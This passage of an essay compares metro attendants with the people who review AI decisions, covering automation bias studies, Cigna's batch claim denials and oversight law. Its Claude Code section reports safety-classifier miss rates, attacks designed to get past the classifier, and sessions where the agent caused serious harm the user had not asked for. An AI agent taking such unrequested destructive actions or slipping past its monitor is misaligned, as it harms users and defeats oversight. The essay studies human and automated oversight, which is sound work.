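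The same account suggests that the public can come to accept driverless trains before anyone has ridden one. The council voted against them twice before approving them. The public went from opposing the plan to supporting it during a council campaign that promised a train every two minutes instead of every four. The unionists opposed the plan, so they had little reason to exaggerate its popularity.

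Public acceptance is a different benefit from reassurance, and it could reduce harm indirectly. If a promise of attendants persuades a city to approve a new line with platform doors, the doors will prevent injuries that the attendants could not. This argument for attendants no longer holds once the public has accepted the line. An operator that relies on it should therefore say at the start what would lead it to withdraw the attendants, so that passengers and staff do not mistake a temporary arrangement for a permanent one.

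### The moral crumple zone

Keeping a person aboard so that someone is responsible can be unfair to that person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operators of automated systems to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system rather than the person. Elish writes that this can happen by accident or by intention.

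One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of a crucial water level, and the operators, misled by other readings, shut off pumps they should have left running. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems but also wrote that, without human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects that they were blamed and the people who had designed the control room and cut corners on maintenance were not.

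Elish chose her cases to illustrate the "moral crumple zone", so they can't show how often it happens. The term fits when a worker had little control over the outcome but took more of the blame than people who had more control. It shouldn't be applied to every front-line worker who gets into trouble.

### Taichung: an attendant under investigation

The attendant in Taichung had very little control because her brake was under a locked cover. Prosecutors still investigated her as a potential defendant, as Su and Wu (2024) reported in *2 workers indicted in Taichung MRT crane accident*. They closed her case because they found that she had not broken emergency procedures. They announced this more than 15 months after the collision.

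The day after the collision, her employer's head of operations said that she and the platform guard had followed procedure but hadn't had enough time, according to Taiwan News. The Control Yuan still listed the conduct of the attendant, the guard and the station manager among the questions for its own inquiry.

Prosecutors charged only the crane's operator and the signaller who directed him. In February 2025 the Taichung District Court convicted both of causing death by negligence. It sentenced the signaller to 14 months and the operator to 12, suspended for three years, and held the signaller more at fault because he had given the instructions. Both were front-line workers, but they don't fit Elish's description, since they controlled the crane directly and used it in a way its manual ruled out. Prosecutors also investigated six others, including the site foreman, but didn't have enough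 evidence to charge them.

Companies can't face criminal charges in Taiwan, so the consequences for them were financial or administrative. Highwealth Construction, the developer, had to pay the city and the metro operator about NT$223 million after they took it to arbitration, according to Taipei Times (2024). The Control Yuan censured the metro operator and the national workplace safety agency, and asked the government to make them correct their faults. No manager faced charges for the locked cover or for the instruction to call the control centre before braking. The attendant nearly became a moral crumple zone, but the prosecutors' decision spared her.

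### Kuala Lumpur: blame within a day

Officials in Kuala Lumpur assigned blame much faster. The day after the 2021 collision, Malaysia's transport minister, Wee Ka Siong, attributed it to the negligence of the driver who had taken the empty train the wrong way (The Nation's *LRT train mishap*, 2021). Wee also announced the suspension of the staff involved, which he called standard procedure, but told reporters that investigators still had to establish whether the cause was human or technical (Idris, *LRT operators on duty last night suspended*, 2021). It is unclear whether the suspended staff faced further discipline. MalaysiaNow's *Tajuddin sacked after outrage over LRT collision gaffe* (2021) reported that the chairman of Prasarana, the operator's parent company, lost his post that week for joking about the crash at a press conference.

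By 10 June officials were citing more causes. Wee now cited technical problems and a communication failure between the driver and the control centre (MalaysiaNow (2021)), and said that the findings were not meant to prove anyone guilty (Malay Mail (2021)). Prasarana's chief executive said that the driver and the control centre had followed procedures at first but abandoned them under pressure from poor radio signals and delays, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Poor signal, delays pushed LRT driver to ignore SOPs* (2021).

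This driver had far more control than the attendant in Taichung and could have stopped the train or checked its direction, so some of the blame was fair. The order of events still resembles Elish's account, because the minister named the person nearest the accident within a day, while the wider causes took more than two weeks to emerge.

The eight passengers who sued Prasarana and its subsidiary Rapid Rail claimed more than RM860,000, according to Free Malaysia Today's *8 commuters sue Rapid Rail, Prasarana over May 2021 LRT crash* (2023). The companies replied that the passengers might be partly or entirely responsible for their own injuries (Mohanakrishnan, *We weren't negligent*, 2023). Another passenger's case will not reach trial until January 2028 (Free Malaysia Today, *Trial of LRT crash victim's suit against Prasarana fixed for 2028*, 2024). A moral crumple zone protects a company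 much less from civil claims than from bad publicity, because a driver who takes the blame usually can't pay the company's damages.

### Cases that point elsewhere

After the Shady Grove collision, investigators named Metrorail's management and board, but not the driver, in their finding of probable cause. Singapore's regulator fined the rail operator SMRT S$2.4 million over a disruption on the East-West Line in September 2024. In *Actions against senior management and technical personnel for lapses*, Singapore's Ministry of Transport explained that investigators had found no criminal wrongdoing by any individual, so the government had no grounds to act against anyone. In Malaysia, a later transport minister sought disciplinary action against the company after a derailment, as the title of *APAD instructed to take maximum disciplinary action against Prasarana* (2026) indicates.

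The worker punished most harshly was a main-line train driver. After a Puyuma Express train derailed in Taiwan in 2018, killing 18 people, a court sentenced the driver to four and a half years in prison and acquitted two senior railway officials, according to Liberty Times. The train had repeatedly lost power because of low air pressure, but the driver made the most dangerous decision himself. He thought the automatic train protection system was causing the problem, switched it off without telling the dispatchers and did not turn it back on.

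These cases are too few and too varied to give a rate. In most of them, the final penalties matched how much control each party had more closely than Elish's examples would suggest. A worker with little control seems to face more danger from the first days of publicity and a long criminal inquiry than from the final penalty.

The cases also weaken accountability as a reason to keep staff on trains. Singapore's regulator penalised SMRT for breaching its licence, and it could do the same to a company whose trains carry no staff. Punishing an attendant who couldn't reach the brake wouldn't make others more careful, because the attendant couldn't have acted differently. The people who chose the lock, the alarms and the procedures had more control, and they could be held accountable for those choices with or without an attendant on the train.

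### A symbolic role, truthfully described

There is a reasonable argument for keeping attendants mainly because passengers like having them there, provided the operator says so openly. Feeling safe on a late train is worth something to a passenger even if the risk of an accident stays the same, and railways already spend money on comfort. A nominal role does damage because people rely on protection that doesn't exist. If the operator says plainly what attendants can and can't do, nobody has to rely on a false claim, and the public can judge whether the comfort is worth the wages.

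Operators have to be just as honest in the rule book. Taichung's operator called its attendants customer-service staff, but its work manual also assigned them a brake that the operator kept locked.

Passengers might also find attendants less reassuring if they knew what the job involves. Learning that an attendant probably can't stop the train before it hits something would do little to change the comfort of passengers who worry about illness or assault, but it might matter more to those who are uneasy about an empty cab. A survey could measure this by accurately describing the attendant's job to half its respondents and comparing their answers with those of the other half.

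One objection is that managers who have a person on every train will put off buying equipment that works better. Taichung offers some evidence of this, because its operator didn't promise to evaluate platform stop buttons until after the collision. But its risk assessments had never considered an object falling from above, so it probably hadn't chosen attendants over buttons for that hazard. In Kuala Lumpur, the operator added a second driver and larger protection zones within three weeks of the collision, so adding staff doesn't always delay engineering. Describing the attendants' role truthfully should make delay harder to justify, because a safety analysis that gives them no credit for stopping trains will show that the hazard still needs a remedy.

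The other objection is that an honest leaflet won't protect the attendant after an accident. Reporters, relatives and prosecutors will still ask what the attendant was doing. A written limit on the attendant's duties and a lawyer paid for by the operator would help, but neither would prevent months of investigation.

Prosecutors cleared the Taichung attendant on the grounds that she had followed the emergency procedures, which put the radio call before the brake. Other attendants might reasonably conclude that they are safer obeying a bad procedure than stopping the train. An operator that wants attendants to brake first has to write that into the procedure, leave the brake unlocked, and promise not to punish anyone who stops a train by mistake.

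## How far the metro comparison holds for people who review AI

Telling an attendant to brake first and ask afterwards makes sense because a needless stop rarely hurts anyone. People who review AI systems often have no such safe choice. A doctor checking software that rejects insurance claims can approve or reject a claim, and either decision may be wrong. A programmer can refuse when an AI agent asks to delete some files, but refusing every request would stop the agent from working. Both need to meet the same five conditions as the attendant. When they fail, the consequences depend on what other safeguards stand between the error and the person it would harm.

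### Hazards, safe states and backup protection

A metro has a fairly short list of hazards, such as another train, a passenger on the track, a caught coat or a fire. Staff can learn what each looks like and practise a response. Someone who reviews AI decisions usually has to judge whether a decision is right, and each case can go wrong in its own way. Anyone can recognise a steel boom across the rails, but a reviewer can't tell a wrongly refused blood test from a rightly refused one without reading the patient's file.

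A stopped train is also safe for nearly everyone aboard, whereas the choices open to a person reviewing an AI's decisions often shift harm from one party to another. Approving or refusing a medical claim determines whether the insurer or the patient pays the bill, and postponing the decision may hurt a patient who is waiting for treatment.

The largest difference is that automatic train protection (ATP) backs up a metro driver, while a person who reviews AI decisions may have no equivalent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 situations on a metro would each end in a collision without intervention, and that ATP prevents 999 of them. A driver with a 50% chance of preventing the remaining collision lowers the expected number from 1 to 0.5. Now suppose an AI system makes 1,000 wrong decisions, each affecting a different person, and a reviewer is the only check. If the reviewer catches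 half, 500 people receive a wrong decision. If the reviewer catches 5%, 950 do.

A driver's role in preventing collisions between trains can therefore be nominal without much harm, because ATP protects against them. A nominal reviewer with no backup leaves almost every error in place, while managers and the public believe that somebody has checked. Some metro hazards also lack a backup. ATP gave no protection against the boom in Taichung, so the attendant with the locked brake was in much the same position as a reviewer who is the only safeguard.

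In other ways, people who review AI are better off than metro staff. The attendant in Taichung had about 12 seconds, while a claims reviewer or a court clerk may have days. An insurer can pay a claim that it wrongly refused, and a programmer can restore a deleted file from a copy, but nobody can undo a collision. Employers can also test reviewers cheaply with planted errors or last year's cases, whereas a railway can't test its staff by putting a drilling jig in front of a passenger train.

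These advantages are only potential. An employer can give a reviewer three days or three seconds for the same file, and a wrong decision, even a reversible one, stands until somebody finds the error and has a reason to correct it.

### Automation bias and what reviewers add

*Automation bias* is the tendency to adopt a machine's advice without checking it independently. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. The Jubilee line drivers who believed that ATO would never let a train leave with a door open risked an error of omission. Complacency, or relying too readily on the machine, is a closely related problem. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that attributes both automation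 bias and complacency to how people divide their attention.

To measure how much a reviewer adds as a safeguard, an experiment has to test whether the person improves the AI's decisions. Many studies test only whether AI improves the person's decisions.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared how accurately people alone, an AI alone and people with the AI's recommendations assessed seven legal requirements. A court may give a default judgment when the person being sued doesn't respond, so in a debt case nobody on the debtor's side points out gaps in the creditor's papers. On the debtor's address, people alone were right 85% of the time, the AI alone 89% and people with the AI 92%, so adding human reviewers cut the AI's error rate by about a quarter. People with the AI beat the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, by one to three percentage points.

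On the seventh requirement, whether the creditor's request matched the original complaint, human review made the result slightly worse. The AI alone was right 93% of the time, and people using it were right 91% of the time. The results also showed some signs of automation bias across the requirements. When the AI was wrong, people who had seen its recommendation tended to be right less often than people working without it, though the differences were small.

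Doctors have not shown a clear advantage over AI working alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI gave either the first opinion or the second. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither reliably beat the AI by itself. A hospital could reasonably conclude from this trial that doctors should use AI, but it would have less reason to conclude that a doctor's signature makes the AI's diagnosis more accurate.

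Seeing a machine's answer can also make an expert's judgement worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could change their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they crossed an important 25% threshold to join the AI's side. This corrected 29 wrong answers but reversed 38 right ones, a net increase of nine errors. A more accurate AI would have shifted that balance, so the nine extra errors are weak evidence about other systems. The 38 reversals are more informative because the experts had already reached the right answer in each case.

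Errors of this kind may also affect some groups more than others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen, published in 2019, in which participants read case files of people awaiting trial, with or without a computer's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and under some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. The participants had started from the score and adjusted too little.

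### Where the five conditions fail

A metro driver can look at all the track the train is about to cover. An AI reviewer often sees only the cases that software sends for review, and so can't notice errors in the rest. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that oversight depends on this routing as well as on the reviewer's competence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software sends on the 10% of cases where its confidence is lowest, these contain 40% of its errors, and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors they see. The reviewer then catches 32% of all errors, and even a perfect reviewer could catch no more than 40%. The study's experiment covered one model and one task and did not observe any reviewers, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure its effect on them.

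Reviewers may also see a case without knowing whether the machine is right. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians on 736 case responses. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with a language model. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer about 65% of the time. That rate was 92% when the wrong advice had no supporting citation and only 35% when it had one.

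Citations also raised the physicians' acceptance of correct advice from 34% to 77%. They seem to have treated a reference as a sign of quality, much as the driver at Shady Grove took the controller's calm replies as a sign that 75 mph was safe. The study used different answers with and without citations, so the citations may not explain the whole gap. But the result is a warning for anyone who plans to help reviewers by giving them more supporting material.

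Explanations have a similarly mixed record. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. A highlighted line in a contract makes checking easy because the reviewer can read it, but a coloured patch on an X-ray may not, because the reviewer still has to interpret the picture.

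The *equipment* condition covers the screen a reviewer works on. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) randomly assigned 2,784 participants to different versions of a task in which they checked figures an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas emissions reports. Participants corrected the AI less often when doing so took extra effort. A form that needs one click to accept a figure and a typed explanation to reject it is a mild version of the locked cover in Taichung. Participants' attitudes to AI also predicted their success better than demographic factors such as age did, so an employer may gain as much from choosing reviewers carefully as from redesigning the form.

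One way to reduce over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*, is to make people record their own answer before they see the machine's. This does not eliminate over-reliance, since the pathology experts had made their own estimates first and still abandoned 38 correct answers.

Those experts also worked with and without time pressure. They gave up right answers at about the same rate either way, roughly 7%, but their estimates were further from the truth when hurried. The numbers were too small for a proper statistical test, and a few dozen reversals can't show what happens when a reviewer has seconds instead of minutes.

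We learn least from experiments about *permission*, because a volunteer who disagrees with the software risks nothing, while a reviewer at work may risk a great deal. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reported the account of Debby Day, who reviewed cases for the American health insurer Cigna for nearly 15 years. Day found wrong names, body parts and diseases in files that nurses had prepared. In one, a nurse had listed a newborn's mother as the patient, and Day's correction prevented an almost certain refusal. She said that her managers put her on a performance plan and warned her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job.

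Day could notice errors and knew how to correct them, but by her account her managers wouldn't accept the time it took. Training her about automation bias would not have helped. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, similarly says that some causes of the bias lie in the design of the software and others in motivation and working conditions, which the organisation using the software controls.

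### Insurance claims at 1.2 seconds each

Day's files at least reached a doctor who read them. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The reporters relied on internal records and interviews with former staff.

The system, called PxDx, compared each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If the two didn't match, the software marked the claim for refusal, and a doctor signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took about ten seconds. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was wrong to describe the process as rejecting claims without examining them. It describes PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payments to doctors.

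At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take doctors 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, which would keep more than 70 doctors working full-time for two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors. For claims of a few hundred dollars, an effective review could cost more than the treatment.

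If the reported figures are right, the doctors failed most of the five conditions. They did not have the patient's file in front of them, so they could not notice that the patient's history justified a test or judge whether it did, and they had no time to look at the file. Their role in catching wrong refusals would then be nominal, however competent they were. This wouldn't show how many refusals were wrong, because a list that matches tests to diagnoses could be accurate with no doctor involved.

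PxDx also shows why a "safe default" can be hard to define. Until 2014, Cigna paid every claim for a certain nerve test without review. It then added the test to the list, expecting to refuse about 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. No doctor read the file under either arrangement, but the second would move the cost of refused claims away from Cigna.

Patients could appeal refusals, but Cigna expected only 5% to appeal those made through PxDx. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reported that about 80% of the refusals Cigna customers appealed were overturned, a figure that may include refusals made in other ways. If both percentages applied to the 300,000 claims, patients would have appealed 15,000 refusals and won 12,000 reversals, and the other 285,000 refusals would have stood without further review. People with strong cases are more likely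 to appeal, so the 80% rate can't be applied to refusals that weren't appealed.

A reversible decision can also take months to reverse on appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records did not show the vitamin deficiency that the test was meant to find. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

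Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead. The judge treated the patients' allegations as true, as courts generally do when ruling on a motion to dismiss. On that basis, the judge reasoned that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request "allegedly cannot even provide oversight" of the algorithm (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Cigna had argued that because its doctors used the system, they made the decisions. The judge replied that the health plans required more than a medical director who "pushes the button" (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025).

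The ruling was only a partial win for the patients. The judge dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits but allowed them to amend those claims. Three of the six patients also lost their claims about the use of PxDx, because Cigna produced evidence that the system hadn't handled their cases and they had no evidence to the contrary. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

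No court has yet decided whether the 1.2-second figure is accurate or whether the process was unlawful. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that both sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, by which time Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. Under their proposed timetable, arguments over whether the case can cover other patients would run until March 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that a suit over software at UnitedHealth, another insurer, has survived a major challenge and forced that company to disclose internal information.

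Axios reported that California's insurance department was working with other states in 2023 to investigate PxDx. The Maine Bureau of Insurance has since examined a different part of Cigna's work, requests for approval before treatment. Its *Examination Report of Cigna Health & Life Insurance Company* (2026) found that Cigna was late in deciding 61 of 299 non-urgent requests from 2023. Cigna refused 34 of those 61, although Maine law treats a request as granted if the insurer misses the deadline. All 152 refusals in the sample lacked some information that the rules require. These findings are useful, and Cigna agreed with many of them, but a regulator can check deadlines and letters without learning whether a reviewer had the time and records to reach a different decision.

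### Approving an AI agent's actions

Software developers have better data on their reviewers, because the program that requests approval can also record the answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally required the user's approval before every command and file change. This should have suited human review. The command had not yet run, so waiting was safe, and the user had a working button, permission to press it and as much time as they liked.

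Users approved 97% of the agent's requests to run commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people had stopped looking. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them for a whole piece of work. Users see a plan once, in ordinary language, and it concerns something they care about, whereas they get dozens of requests to run commands. The two rates don't measure the same thing, though, because people may reject a plan when they want something different.

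Anthropic tested the suspicion with a planted error. A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study, and partway through each session it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). A *classifier*, a program that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

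| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than the classifier alone (89.0%). The share for the testers alone was 13.6%.

Loss of attention probably explains much of the testers' failure. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The Jubilee line driver who pressed the start buttons as soon as the blue light came on had fallen into a similar habit. But attention can't be the whole explanation, because even the early refusal rate was very low. The testers were also working in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and programmers may take more care with their own files.

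By June 2026, 62% of users had at some time turned off approvals or told the program not to ask again about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem "approval fatigue". A safeguard that constantly interrupts people can protect them less than one that rarely does, because they find a way around it.

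In Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, the classifier does the routine checks. The classifier blocks actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own working environment, and the agent then looks for another way or asks the user. Anthropic introduced auto mode as a preview in March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and made it the default on its individual and team plans in August. In October, the company announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

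The classifier does roughly for an agent what ATP does for a train, enforcing limits whoever is driving, but it is a much weaker protection. It missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study. In a separate test with attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, it still missed 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it. Engineers design ATP around worst-case braking and make it stop the train if ATP itself fails, whereas a classifier that misses a dangerous command lets it run.

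Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, since an agent that interrupts less is more useful to its customers. The planted test counted only dangerous commands, so a program that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People who choose manual approval may do riskier work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Still, the gap between 143 and 937 is too large for a moderate bias in the test to reverse.

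People still do some of the reviewing. Anthropic advises users to check the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to systems that customers rely on. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding but goes back to manual review when the agent comments on a colleague's work. Human review makes sense in both cases because the decisions are few and the reviewer has information about the consequences that the classifier may lack.

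Auto mode also hands control back to the user after blocking three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. By then the agent may have been running for hours without anyone watching, and the next request is likely to be harder to judge than usual. The user is in the same position as a remote operator called to a train that has just failed. Anthropic's experiment tested people who had been approving commands throughout the session, so it doesn't show how well people judge a command when they have just been called back.

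## Which AI oversight rules risk requiring only a nominal human

Anthropic could let a classifier handle most approvals because no law required programmers to approve every command. Employers, insurers and armed forces often have less choice, because the law requires a person in the process. How much that person helps depends partly on the law's wording. If a rule requires only that somebody be involved, a company can keep complying long after that person has stopped making any difference.

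Some rules require anyone who uses an AI system to arrange for a person to oversee it. Others apply only to decisions made without a person, so a company can avoid them by adding one. That gives the company a reason to appoint a reviewer even if it expects nothing from the review.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including those used in recruitment, credit checks and border control, and AI built into products such as medical devices. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, current to 27 July 2026, the provider (usually the company that built the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it "in a safe state".

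This wording covers knowledge, permission and equipment fairly well but is weaker on noticing errors. Overseers must be able to monitor the system and "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness may not help much. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites evidence that the bias persists after training and even after explicit instructions to check the machine.

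Article 14 also sets no minimum time for reviewing a case. A reviewer with 40 cases in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If the employer raises the load to 400, the reviewer has 72 seconds for each, but still has the same training, authority and stop button. A regulator could argue that such oversight is no longer effective, but the Act contains no figure to support the argument.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation matters because two people who each accept 40% of false matches will both accept only 16% if they judge independently, but 40% if the second follows the first.

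This check need not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate, but police may need it as much as anyone. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which officers judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

None of these duties applies yet. They were postponed by the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cobalt, another law firm, says the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and policing and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. It attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards and guidelines. That is a fair reason, because the word "effectively" gives engineers very little guidance, but the delay leaves people without this protection for 16 months longer than planned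 in the first group and a year longer in the second.

### "Solely automated" decisions in Europe and Britain

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", with exceptions for some contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Read literally, "solely" would exclude any decision that involved a single click by a clerk. European regulators reject that reading. Green quotes their guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

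The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. When an applicant who had been refused credit asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency argued that the lender had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

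This ruling makes a nominal reviewer less useful as a way around Article 22, because the article can apply when a lender draws strongly on the score, even if a person signs the letter. But the ruling sets no threshold for "strongly", so while a bank that follows 99% of low scores plainly meets the test, one that follows 70% would be harder to judge.

Britain inherited Article 22 and has since replaced it. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Under that wording, a single click should not count as human involvement. But the section also permits most solely automated decisions, provided that people can learn about them, comment on them, obtain human intervention and contest the result. While the bill was before Parliament, Public Law Project, a legal charity,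 objected that it would remove an existing right except for decisions using specially protected data, such as health records.

These safeguards depend on how the employer classifies the decision. A job applicant rejected by software alone can contest the result under the Act, but loses that particular right if a manager's review counts as meaningful. A token review that nobody challenges can therefore miss an error and also prevent the applicant from using that right to correct it.

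The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has drafted criteria for telling real reviews from token ones. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026) says the reviewer should be suitably trained, consider the relevant data, have authority to change the result and act before it affects anyone. The organisation should also record the reviewer's part in the decision. The draft will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

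The reviewer must meet these criteria in every case, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Reviewing 10,000 applicants for five minutes each takes 833 hours, or about five months for one full-time employee. An employer who can't staff that would do better to admit that the decisions are automated and handle challenges to them properly than to have someone spend 30 seconds on each applicant.

Many employers seem to have done neither. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making solely automated hiring decisions, the legal publisher Chambers reported. Many described their software as decision support, although humans often weren't meaningfully involved, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The sample is small, and the finding doesn't show how many good candidates the software rejected. Still, it is more direct evidence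 of nominal review than exists for most of these rules.

The Act has two further weaknesses. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations declaring whether a given arrangement counts as meaningful involvement. For the intelligence services, the restriction does not apply to a process that includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A process would meet that wording even if the officer never used the opportunity.

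### California: privacy, dismissal and medical claims

California has defined human involvement in binding rules. Under CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), issued by the state's privacy agency, reviewers must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Companies must comply with the rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027, according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

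A company whose reviewers meet the definition is exempt from those rules. National Law Review predicts that fairly senior staff will do the reviewing, since they are the most likely to have the authority. They may also have the least time for reviewing, and the definition doesn't mention time.

California has one useful measure against nominal reviewers. If a person takes part in an automated decision but doesn't meet the state's definition of human involvement, the company must tell consumers what that person does. A metro could similarly tell passengers honestly what its attendants do. But a company that wrongly believes its reviewers meet the definition won't give the notice, and the definition doesn't require the company to test them.

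The privacy rules exclude information that a customer gives an insurer as part of a claim. A separate California law, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. Only a licensed doctor or other professional competent in the relevant field may refuse treatment as medically unnecessary, and only after considering the patient's medical history and circumstances and the treating provider's recommendation. State regulators can inspect the software. A doctor who signed refusals in batches without opening the files, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, could hardly claim to have complied. However, the law sets deadlines that make insurers decide quickly, and it sets no minimum time for the doctor to read each file.

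California's newest rule concerns dismissal. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several AI bills (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*), including the No Robo Bosses Act. Maxwell (2026), in *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, described the Act as the first US ban on dismissals decided by AI alone. Employers must also have a person verify decisions that AI assists (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*).

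*Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), written by the employers' law firm CDF Labor Law before Newsom signed the bill, explains how the law will work from 1 July 2027. An employer that relies "primarily" on software to discipline or dismiss someone must have a person corroborate the output. If the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it misleading, the employer may not rely on it. The employer must also give the worker a notice that names a contact and explains how to get a description of the data used.

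The law allows the reviewer to corroborate the result with the same data that produced it. Suppose software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker for slow scanning, when the cause was a faulty scanner. A reviewer who looks only at the scanning times will confirm the error. Interviewing the worker might reveal it, but the law doesn't require an interview.

The penalty may also be too low to make careful reviews worth their cost. If the state caught one violation in 50, a $500 fine would cost an employer an average of $10 per improper dismissal, less than a manager earns in half an hour. The state can also order the employer to reinstate the worker, which may be a stronger deterrent.

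Newsom vetoed two AI bills meant to protect health workers, but *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) reports that he signed another that keeps licensed health workers as the decision-makers in clinical settings. Making a nurse the decision-maker gives the nurse permission to disagree with the software, but not necessarily the time to do so.

### Autonomous weapons

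The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in January 2023, requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each strike. A commander might exercise that judgment by choosing where and when to switch on a weapon that then selects its own targets.

The directive has stricter requirements for equipment and evidence than most civilian rules. Operators need training, displays they can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed forces must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

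Some human-supervised defensive weapons, such as those that shoot down missiles aimed at a ship or base, don't need the senior review. There is a practical case for this exemption, since their operators may have only seconds to act. But a supervisor who can't assess a target before the weapon fires has only a nominal role in preventing a mistaken strike, even with a working stop button. The useful human decision comes earlier, when someone judges whether friendly aircraft are near enough to make automatic fire too dangerous.

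### A person in a driverless vehicle

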